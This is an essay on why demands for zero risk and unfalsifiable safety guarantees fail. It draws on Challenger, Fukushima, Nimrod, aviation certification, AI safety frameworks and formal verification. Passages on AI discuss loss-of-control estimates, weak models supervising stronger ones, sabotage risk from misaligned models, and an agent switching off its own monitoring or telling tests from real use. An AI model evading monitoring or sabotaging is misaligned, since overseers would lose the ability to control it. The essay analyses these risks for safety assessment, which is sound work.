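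Extinction also removes the chance to learn from it, because nobody would be left to investigate. Aviation, by contrast, became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the next aircraft. A long history without an extinction is less reassuring than it seems, because people can look back only on a history they survived.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on probability and former options trader, and four co-authors made an influential version of this argument in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local. Where harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible global ruin, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, and they would forbid the action without scientific near-certainty that it is safe. They placed genetically modified crops in this second category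 but not nuclear power, whose accidents they regard as more contained. The results depend heavily on who decides what counts as potential ruin, and many biologists would dispute the judgement about crops. Even this extremely strict standard allows some risk, because it requires near-certainty rather than certainty.

### What the calls to prohibit superintelligence ask for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, were among those who signed it.

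Whether that amounts to a demand for zero depends on the word "safely". Evidence could meet the condition if the word has its ISO/IEC sense, which allows for tolerable risk, but not if it means free of all risk. The statement doesn't define the word or specify how many scientists make a consensus. Russell, who also signed, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which suggests the first sense. The requirement of public support doesn't concern the level of risk, but it may be just as hard to meet. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, mentions a September 2026 poll of about 2,300 people in which 64% thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, though critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions.

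The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, takes a harder line. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". It argues that such a system would very probably pursue its own goals, and that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones. If the risk is that large, it would support a ban under almost any standard, even quite a lax one. The prediction is conditional on present methods, so it leaves open that much better methods could change the answer.

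In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act at once rather than wait for another warning shot. That is an argument about timing. Someone can support prohibiting a kind of system without believing that every risk above zero is intolerable, just as a country can ban a pesticide because it is too dangerous.

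Legislators have taken up the idea in both the United States and Britain, with bills that Perrigo (2026) describes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the British parliament asked Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said this was not the right approach. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that Senator Sanders's American bill would ban. If so, the drafters could fix the bill's definition without changing how much risk they are prepared to accept.

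### When every probability becomes decisive

Some defenders of zero go further than these campaigners and treat extinction as infinitely bad. Expected loss is probability multiplied by severity, so any chance of extinction above zero then has an infinite expected loss, and a one in ten chance counts as no worse than a one in a trillion chance. Refusing to build advanced AI also carries some chance of extinction, since the AI might have helped to stop an engineered pandemic. The argument therefore counts equally against building it and not building it, and gives no way to choose between them.

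One repair is to stop treating ruin as infinitely bad and choose the option with the lowest total chance of it. Suppose that humanity has a 1% chance of extinction this century without advanced AI, that building it would halve this chance, and that the AI itself adds a 10% risk. Building it raises the total from 1% to about 10.5%, so it should not go ahead. If the AI adds only 0.1%, building it lowers the total to about 0.6%. A demand for zero risk from the AI would forbid building it in both cases, including the one where building it makes extinction less likely.

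Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that it need not be permanent. At 1% a century, waiting ten years adds at most about 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk. If research during those ten years would reduce the risk from AI from 10% to 9%, the delay would remove at least ten times as much risk as it adds. I think this is the strongest form of the case, and it does not require anyone to show that a risk is zero.

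The sum leaves out people who would die during those ten years from diseases that AI might have cured, and anyone who gives extinction absolute priority has to ignore them, however many there are. The sum also assumes that the ban holds. If a less careful developer builds the system in secret, the delay may make things worse.

The argument then depends on how large the risk from AI is, and informed people disagree widely about that. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen himself thinks that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people could fight back with other AI systems. He worries more about people using AI against each other. He and MIRI disagree mainly about whether great intelligence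 brings good values. Franzen believes it does but offers little evidence, and MIRI's contrary prediction is also untested because nobody has observed a superintelligence.

### Two finite proposals from the same camp

Some of the people most worried about extinction have proposed risk limits above zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in late 2025 that he wanted AI companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control was no more than one in 100 million, a level he compared with requirements for nuclear reactors. If loss of control killed everyone, a risk at that limit would mean about 80 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, or roughly a million times Russell's limit.

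So Russell's limit is finite, and on Hubinger's estimate today's developers are far from meeting it. Testing can't show that a system meets it, because by the rule of three that would take a clean record of 300 million years. A company could show this only with an argument about how the system works, and Russell complains that companies can't justify even the much higher risks they admit to.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed that companies calculate the probability that people lose control of a highly advanced AI. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, scientists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three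 in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculation, later insisted that ignition had never been possible.

In 2025, Tegmark and three colleagues estimated how often weaker AI models could successfully supervise stronger ones as the gap in ability grew. They tested the models in four games and rated both sides as chess players are rated. At a gap where the stronger side would normally win ten games for each one it lost, the estimated success rate was about 52% in a debating game and less than 14% in the other three. Tegmark has put the Compton constant for a race to build such systems above 90%.

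That figure relies on a long extrapolation from simple games to the control of a superintelligence, and a sceptic could fairly reject it. But they would have to name the assumption they dispute and propose a better one, as Bethe could using the physics of the atmosphere. AI researchers have no comparable theory yet, so two companies that calculated the constant honestly might get answers that differ by a factor of a thousand.

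## Safety guarantees that no evidence could refute

An organisation may have to record a risk assessment even when it can't calculate the risk. The owner of the wet staircase has evidence for one fall in about 27 years, and the council officer wants no falls. Suppose the owner's manager writes "falls: practically impossible" on the form. A consultant who has to support that claim will collect the reasons to think the stairs are safe (the treads, the handrail, a year without an accident) and leave out the reasons to doubt it. When a visitor falls, the manager says that the visitor was running and the assessment covered only people who walk, but the manager could have found a similar excuse for any other fall.

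A claim is unfalsifiable when its maker would accept no observation as proof that it is wrong. Nobody involved with the staircase had to lie to make such a claim. The manager may have believed the phrase, the consultant did the job the owner paid for, and the visitor may really have been running. But the conclusion came before the evidence, and nobody wrote down in advance what it covered. Investigators found much of this sequence in three well-known disasters, though not every part in each.

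### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the investigating commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman compared the estimates he had heard of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

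Past rockets suggested a much higher risk. The range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature rockets might fail 1 time in 50, and that great care might bring this a little below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. Because the Shuttle did, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. They had treated a requirement as an estimate, and their objection let them disregard every recorded failure.

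The Shuttle's own record was too short to show that the risk of losing one was low. It had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight, and by the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss rule out only a loss rate worse than about one in eight.

During those flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The designers had never intended any erosion. In one case the gas had eaten away a third of a ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only after a cut one full radius deep, officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, and argued that even if the bridge is still standing, its design has failed and there is no safety factor.

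He found the same loosening in the rules for the main engines. American aviation regulators treat a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. The earliest cracks found in the blades of one Shuttle pump came after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit for using the blades. Some later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Officials also decided to count a blade as failed only if it broke right through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

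NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as managers claimed, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The flight record could therefore refute the managers' figure, but only after shuttles had been lost. Their reasoning was harder to refute, because they took a successful flight as evidence of safety even when the seals came back damaged. Feynman suggested that they either wanted to reassure the government to keep their funding, or sincerely believed the figure and had lost touch with their own engineers.

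### The Japanese "safety myth"

In Japan, the claim that nuclear plants were safe did not include a number. In the foreword to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the agency's director general describes a widespread assumption that Japanese plants were so safe that an accident on the scale of Fukushima Daiichi was "simply unthinkable". Plant operators accepted the assumption, and neither regulators nor the government challenged it. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Tokyo Electric Power Company's Fukushima Daiichi plant and destroyed most of its backup power. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

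The Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, appointed by Japan's parliament, found that the regulator had told operators they could ignore the possibility of a station blackout, in which a plant loses its power supply, because one was unlikely and the plants had other protections. Only after telling them this did the regulator ask the operators for a report justifying the decision.

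The assumption also gave the company reasons not to prepare. TEPCO (2012) admitted in a reform plan that it had taken no further measures against severe accidents after completing a set in 2002. It had feared that admitting the need for more would help people who sued it, that visible precautions would alarm the plant's neighbours and encourage the anti-nuclear movement, and that it might have to shut reactors until the work was finished. Once a company has told the public that a severe accident can't happen, any new precaution against one looks like an admission that it can. The Taipei Times (2012) reported that the company meanwhile obsessed over fixing minor problems to improve its operating record. When the power failed, workers had to read an accident manual by flashlight, and some of its diagrams had sections missing.

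TEPCO's admission is credible because it was damaging to make. But the same plan also lists more ordinary causes, including staff overloaded with quality-assurance paperwork and too few engineers who understood the whole plant. TEPCO's tsunami assessors had assumed a height of 5.7 metres, which they considered cautious because the highest wave on record there was 3.1 metres. A trial calculation had produced 15.7 metres, and the water in 2011 reached about 14 metres. The safety myth helps explain why nobody acted on the higher figure, but the company had also relied too heavily on one method of estimating wave heights.

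Afterwards TEPCO blamed the accident on an unexpected tsunami. The commission called this an attempt to avoid responsibility, because the company and the regulator had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. But according to Suzuki (2026), in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a criminal court did not accept that TEPCO's managers could have predicted such a huge tsunami.

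Suzuki fears that the stricter rules Japan has since adopted are creating a new myth. He compares the regulator to a teacher who sets homework. An operator that completes every item counts as safe, so it has little reason to look for hazards the regulator missed. Executives at the operators told the investigators much the same, although they have an obvious interest in lighter rules. Suzuki concedes that the new rules at least treat an accident as possible and require evacuation plans.

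### The Nimrod safety case

British military regulations required a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969, but nobody had demanded zero risk. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel escaped during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost of the safety case the ministry actually got at £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work between 2001 and 2005. The executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says those involved widely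 assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence about a rare fire, particularly since engineers had added more hot ducting in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

Because the conclusion was already settled, the analysis became a paperwork exercise. BAE left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft was among those left open and unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team then graded that hazard "Tolerable", and the independent adviser signed off the work without having read BAE's reports. According to Army Technology, the project team's leader told the inquest that the team had graded such an explosion "improbable" and should have graded it higher, which would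 have led to further action. He did not argue that the accident fell outside the safety case.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that many military safety cases are written to argue that a system is safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe. He considers safety cases invaluable, but wanted the ministry to rename them "Risk Cases". He also agreed with two academics that the claim should be that "the risks are controlled", since no system is absolutely safe. A new name alone probably wouldn't achieve much, because an author can just as easily assume that risks are controlled as that an aircraft is safe. His proposal that the people who fly and repair the aircraft should help to write the case looks more useful, because very few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that its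 safety case existed.

### What aviation means by "extremely improbable"

Civil aviation regulators have to approve aircraft whose reliability nobody can test in advance, and they are more open about this limitation. Their rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as no more than one in a billion flight-hours. For mechanical and electrical parts, engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the rates. If two pumps fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

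Engineers have no comparable rates for software, so they don't assign any. The industry's standard, DO-178C, sorts programs into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. If a failure could cause a crash, the program is Level A and its developers must meet 71 objectives. One is to show by testing that every condition in every decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. A program that can't affect safety is Level E and has no objectives to meet. The level describes how carefully people built and checked the program, and the standard states that it doesn't imply a failure rate.

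This kind of rigour is worth having. The Shuttle's flight software impressed Feynman more than any other part of the vehicle. A separate team tested it as if they were a hostile customer, and NASA treated any error they found as very serious. An auditor can also check a claim that software has met Level A. But somebody still has to declare that catastrophic failures of the whole aircraft, which depends on its software, are extremely improbable.

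The sociologist John Downer criticises this last step in his book *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that no set of tests and calculations could establish such extreme reliability before an airliner enters service, so certification gives the public a false impression that experts have measured it. One of his examples is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988. Engineers had good reasons to expect that a crack in the fuselage would release the cabin pressure safely before it could spread that far, but they were wrong.

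The industry can reply that its aircraft hardly ever crash. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in about 78 million flights across 2023 and 2024. Downer doesn't dispute that airliners are very safe, but he thinks they became so because manufacturers changed their designs slowly and learned from decades of accidents, and that the certifiers' calculations are wrongly credited with the result.

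The service record is good evidence about designs that have been flying for years, but weaker evidence about a new feature. Boeing's 737 MAX had a new system that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, so it rated the hazard as less than catastrophic. Two of the aircraft crashed within two years of the model's first commercial flight, killing 346 people.

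### "Ruled out" and "very low" in AI

AI developers have no record like aviation's, and they replace their models every few months. When they release one, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and the tests they ran on it. Some cards state whether the developer has "ruled out" a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon.

One demonstration of a capability would refute a claim to have ruled it out. But the evidence for such a claim usually consists of tests that the model failed, and a tester with better tools or more patience might have got better results from the same model. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, but that several companies treat the result as an upper bound.

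The opposite claim, that a dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out", can't be refuted by more tests in which the model fails to show the capability, because such tests can't prove that it is absent. The claim gives little information about the model, but it can be a sensible reason to act. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, on the grounds that it could not clearly rule out the need for them, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. A company that adopts this rule still has to decide how much doubt justifies stricter safeguards. If any doubt is enough, the rule becomes a demand for zero risk.

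Verbal grades are vaguer still. In a pilot report on sabotage later that year, Anthropic rated as "very low, but not completely negligible" the risk that misaligned actions by Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe. A reader can't tell whether that means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, the same gap that separated the estimates of NASA's engineers and managers. A catastrophe wouldn't prove the grade wrong either, since very unlikely events sometimes happen.

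The report's reasoning is easier to test than its headline. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't carry out complex sabotage without getting caught, and it based the grade partly on these two premises. Outsiders can look for evidence against either premise, and finding it would give the company a reason to withdraw the grade.

The most direct attack on this style of assurance came from Collman and his co-authors in 2025, in a MIRI series that represents only the authors' own opinions. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described any process for assigning probabilities. They also quoted sentences from the frameworks and inserted the words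 they thought the companies had left out. For example, where Google DeepMind wrote about models that "pose risks of severe harm", they added "we assess to" before "pose" as a reminder that the company might have missed something.

In its framework, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. It also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a risk is no evidence that the risk is small, and that a company with grounds to omit a risk should be able to state an upper bound on it.

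The companies have revised several of these documents since, so parts of the criticism may be out of date. The reviewers' central demand is for numbers, but a number is useful only if other people can see how it was reached and what would change it. The reviewers cite NASA as a mature organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure, but the estimate NASA's managers had in 1986 was off by a factor of about a thousand. Collman and colleagues partly accept this condition, since they want figures published so that critics can attack them. They give no figure for their own view that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, and they could say which discoveries would change their minds.

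### A test for any safety claim

Evidence can refute a safety claim only if its maker specifies the harm, the scope, the period, the degree of confidence, and the observation that would lead them to withdraw the claim.

If a guarantee defines harm vaguely, people can later narrow the definition, as Shuttle officials did when they stopped counting cracked blades as failures. A safety case is supposed to specify the harm and the scope, which covers who will use the system, for what and under which conditions. In practice, authors often leave their assumptions unwritten. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that it then takes a good deal of investigation to recognise how a later change affects the argument.

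It is easy to set a risk limit and forget to state the period it covers. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which proposes that AI developers should have to show regulators that their risks fall below set limits, words its limits more precisely than most. It cites an engineering standard under which an "incredible" failure has a chance of less than one in ten million, and it likewise ties its own phrases to numbers. "Highly unlikely", for instance, means 1 in 100,000, which is its illustrative limit for AI escaping human control. But it doesn't specify whether that limit applies to a year, a model or a company. If the limit applied to each new model and developers released 50 a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 2,000 a year.

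The AI agent that handles payments could come with a claim like this: "In the six months after release, fewer than one in 10,000 runs on our own website will send an unauthorised payment of more than $1,000. We have 95% confidence in this because we saw no such payments in 30,000 test runs drawn at random from real customers' tasks. We will withdraw the claim if we see three such payments in the first 5,000 runs after release, or if we learn that the model could tell our tests from real use." If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of seeing three such payments in 5,000 runs would be only about 1%. A customer might well want a stronger claim, but everybody would know when this one had failed.

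Anyone who claims that a system will not cause a catastrophe has to specify an earlier warning that would make them withdraw the claim, because nobody can wait for repeated catastrophes to disprove it. One such warning is an AI agent trying to switch off its own monitoring. For the Space Shuttle, it would have been erosion of the O-rings. Before the first launch, NASA could have committed in writing to ground the fleet after any erosion until engineers understood the cause.

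## What a mathematical proof about software covers, and how it has been sold

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a written specification. The proof can cover every input a program might receive, which no amount of testing can do. Formal verification is the closest engineers come to demonstrating zero risk, and vendors have sometimes sold it as proof that no risk remains. But the proof covers only the model, not the physical machine the buyer relies on.

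### A proof about a spending limit

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent make payments and wants it to spend no more than $1,000 a day. A programmer puts a small gate between the agent and the bank. The gate keeps a running total, which starts each day at zero. When the agent asks to pay an amount *a*, the gate adds *a* to the total. If the result is at most 1,000, the gate makes the payment and stores the new total. Otherwise it rejects the payment and leaves the total unchanged.

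The specification is that the total never exceeds 1,000, and the model is a mathematical version of the gate's rules. The proof has two steps. First, the total starts at zero, which is within the limit. Second, if the total is within the limit before a request, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the gate either keeps the old total or replaces it with one that it has just checked. So the total stays within the limit after any number of requests, whatever amounts the agent asks for. (Proving something about the agent itself is a much harder problem.)

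The theorem is true, but the shop can still lose money. The gate will approve payments of $1,000 a day to a thief, because the specification doesn't restrict who receives the money. The specification also doesn't require amounts to be positive. If the agent records a fake refund as a payment of −$5,000, the total drops to −$5,000, and the gate will then approve a payment of $6,000, which brings the total to exactly the $1,000 the theorem allows. The specification didn't capture what the shop wanted, and the proof couldn't reveal this because it shows only that the program meets the specification.

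The model can also differ from the machine. Numbers in the model have no upper limit, but many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, where the largest is 2,147,483,647. On a typical computer, adding 1 to that number gives −2,147,483,648. If the agent has spent $1 and then asks for $2,147,483,647, the gate calculates this negative total, which is below 1,000, and tries to pay.

A careful verifier would model 32-bit arithmetic and catch this. But the verifier would still have to trust the compiler (which translates code into machine instructions), the processor that runs those instructions, and the software that checked the proof. "Trusted computing base" is the specialist term for the parts that a proof assumes are correct, including the specification.

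### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a chip called VIPER for systems in which a computer error could kill people. Their leader, John Cullyer, was worried about catastrophes caused by computers, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The team kept the chip simple, made it halt when it detected an error, and set out to prove its design correct.

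A direct proof was beyond the methods of the time, so the team wrote four descriptions of the chip, each more detailed than the one before. The top-level specification set out what each instruction should do, the major-state machine described the steps in carrying it out, the block model described the chip's main components, and the fourth gave the individual logic gates. If each description correctly implemented the one above it, the gates would implement the specification.

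At the end of 1986 the team wrote that it had used formal methods to prove that the gates conformed to the specification, although the same paper said that part of the chain was unfinished. The marketing was less careful. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) quotes a 1988 advertisement that called VIPER the first commercial microprocessor with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and *Electronics Weekly* called it "failsafe".

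Meanwhile, the laboratory had hired computer scientists at Cambridge to check the upper links by machine. Cullyer had connected the top two descriptions with a handwritten proof that took three weeks. The machine-checked version, which Cohn (1988) presented in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, took six months and more than a million logical steps. It showed that Cullyer's proof had reached a false conclusion. In the description called the major-state machine, for example, the chip checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one it had just fetched. The mistakes did not affect the chips themselves, because the team had written that description only for the proof. But a careful expert had missed them, which is a good argument for having a computer check every step.

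Cohn next tried to connect the specification directly to the block model, but stopped in 1988 after more than seven million steps. Finishing would have taken much more work for what Cohn called a "dwindling research interest". Some of the results looked right, but those for addition, subtraction and comparison were "neither obviously correct nor incorrect", and Cohn urged great care before calling the block model verified. Cohn also pointed out that no proof could show that the specification matched the designers' intentions, or that a physical chip matched the gate-level description.

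NASA commissioned Brock and Hunt, of the Texas firm Computational Logic, to review the work. They found that the bottom link, from the block model to the gates, was also incomplete. The team had simulated the gates with more than 6,000 input patterns, each standing for many cases, but had never proved that the patterns covered every case. It had also divided the arithmetic unit into eight slices and checked the slices, relying on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole.

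The specification had gaps too. It left out an important safety feature, which halts VIPER if its memory fails to respond in time. It also defined addition as an operation on strings of bits, without showing that the result represents the sum of two whole numbers. A programmer therefore couldn't use the specification to prove that a VIPER program added correctly, even if the chain of proofs had been complete.

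Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", though its team had simulated it extensively. Their company, Computational Logic, was developing its own verified processor, so it could be seen as a rival. But Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft of their review. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project by then, conceded in the review's foreword that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a mathematical proof of any physical device. No one had found an error in the design of the chips.

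### The lawsuit over the word "proof"

Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had put much of its limited capital into VIPER technology licensed from the ministry. In April 1988, a defence minister told Parliament that critical defence equipment would probably use VIPER from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). But the chip was too simple and slow for many jobs, and engineers preferred familiar processors, even ones with known bugs. MacKenzie found only one defence project that had adopted VIPER by the time of the lawsuit, and one civil use, in signals at Australian railway crossings.

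Charter took the ministry to the High Court in January 1991. One of its complaints was that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by describing the design as proved. The ministry contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before a judge could hear it. Hansard (1991) records that in May the ministry acknowledged a "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved. The ministry still considered VIPER the best design available for safety-critical work, but was not using it in any of its own safety-critical systems.

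MacKenzie's *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991) says the controversy reveals a "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'". Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, colleagues of Brock and Hunt, defined a formal proof as a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed mechanical rule. Few proofs in mathematics journals meet that definition, because mathematicians leave out routine steps and rely on colleagues to notice mistakes. After the lawsuit had collapsed, Martyn Thomas, head of the software firm Praxis, defended VIPER by arguing that most of mathematics is unproven if only formal proofs count, and that informal proof was good enough for him.

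Thomas was right about mathematics, but that doesn't justify the advertisement. An informal proof still has to deal with every case, and mathematicians would consider Cohn's work unfinished because it left even addition unresolved.

In April 1991 the ministry issued a standard for safety-critical software that treated the two meanings separately. It defined a "formal proof" much as Boyer and Moore did, and a "rigorous argument" as one at the level of a scientific paper submitted for peer review. The standard accepted rigorous arguments as a lower level of assurance, but not as a substitute for formal proof. If the ministry had used those terms when it licensed VIPER, Charter would have better understood what it was buying.

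### What seL4's developers admit they assume

The developers of seL4 have been much more open about the limits of their proof. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart, so that a fault in a drone's camera software, for example, need not affect its flight controls. In 2009 the developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires and nothing else. *seL4* states in its abstract that the proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. For some processors, the developers have since removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the machine code matches the C code.

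seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what users still have to trust. On ARM processors this includes about 340 lines of assembly code, which the proof takes to be correct, and about 1,200 lines that start the system up. Users must also trust that devices with direct access to memory will not overwrite the kernel. The developers openly admit that one of their assumptions is false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could escape, but it leaves out timing. A hostile program might therefore learn something by measuring how long an operation takes. As the developers put it, there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

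A journalist who calls such a system "unhackable" makes a zero-risk claim that its developers explicitly declined to make. An attacker could still exploit timing, a faulty device or a badly configured system, because the theorems don't rule these out. The developers' narrower claim is more useful to a security team, which can focus on a short list of assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code.

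The record so far supports the narrower claim. seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years. Over the same period, they report finding small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code. These figures come from the developers, who have an obvious interest in them, but outsiders can inspect the code and have a motive to find defects. The developers also run hundreds of tests on every change, partly to check that the specification describes what they wanted.

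### Where the bugs were

Independent researchers have found a similar pattern elsewhere. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16:

| Where the bug was | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
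| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols, the rules by which servers coordinate | 0 |

The zero in the last row is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in mature unverified systems.

Many of the bugs in the connecting code came from mundane assumptions. A system called Verdi treated the result of one network read as a client's entire request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Another system, Chapar, used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated old update could then overwrite a newer one. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, which is serious in systems that keep several copies of data so that they stay available.

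One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, the third system. A client that receives no reply may send its request again, and most applications expect the server to carry it out only once. IronFleet's code ensured this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. An application that processed payments on such a server could pay the same bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee, and added a comment to the code saying so.

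The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's verification tools. When the program that searches for proofs crashed, another tool misread its output and reported success, so any program would pass, even one that asserted a falsehood. The researchers found this by accident, because the copy of the proof-searching program supplied with IronFleet crashed every time it ran.

Fonseca and colleagues caution against generalising from 16 bugs in three research prototypes, but their results suggest testing the boundary between verified and unverified parts. They built a set of tests aimed mainly at that boundary, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

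Compilers offer a more direct comparison between verified and unverified software. In a study that seL4's developers cite, researchers generated random C programs, ran them through 11 compilers and looked for disagreements. They reported 325 bugs, and every compiler had some. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its output behaves as the original program requires. Six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end made compiled programs give wrong answers. Two more bugs arose because the formal model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, although the next tool in the chain caught the resulting errors.

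CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. The researchers spent about six years of processor time trying to make the newer version produce wrong code, and failed. Most optimisation takes place in a compiler's middle stage, where they had found bugs in every other compiler but none in CompCert.

### The SP1 announcement

In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified the core of SP1 Hypercube. SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine that runs a program and produces a cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly, so others can trust the result without rerunning it. The companies used Lean, a proof checker, to compare SP1 with the official definition of RISC-V, the instruction set it runs. Their announcement claimed "correctness" for 62 instructions. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*,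 a review published by the Ethereum Foundation, Gunton (2026) counted complete and correct proofs for 51.

An ordinary test suite exposed the first problem. One RISC-V instruction, JALR, adds two numbers to find where in the program to jump, then sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1 left out that last step. If the sum was 1,001, the program should have jumped to 1,000, but SP1 crashed when it tried to produce the certificate. The theorem about JALR was still true, because it assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four and so excluded every input that triggered the bug. An attacker might have used the bug to stall a system, but not to certify a false result. Compilers almost never produce such jumps, and Succinct fixed the problem in its next release.

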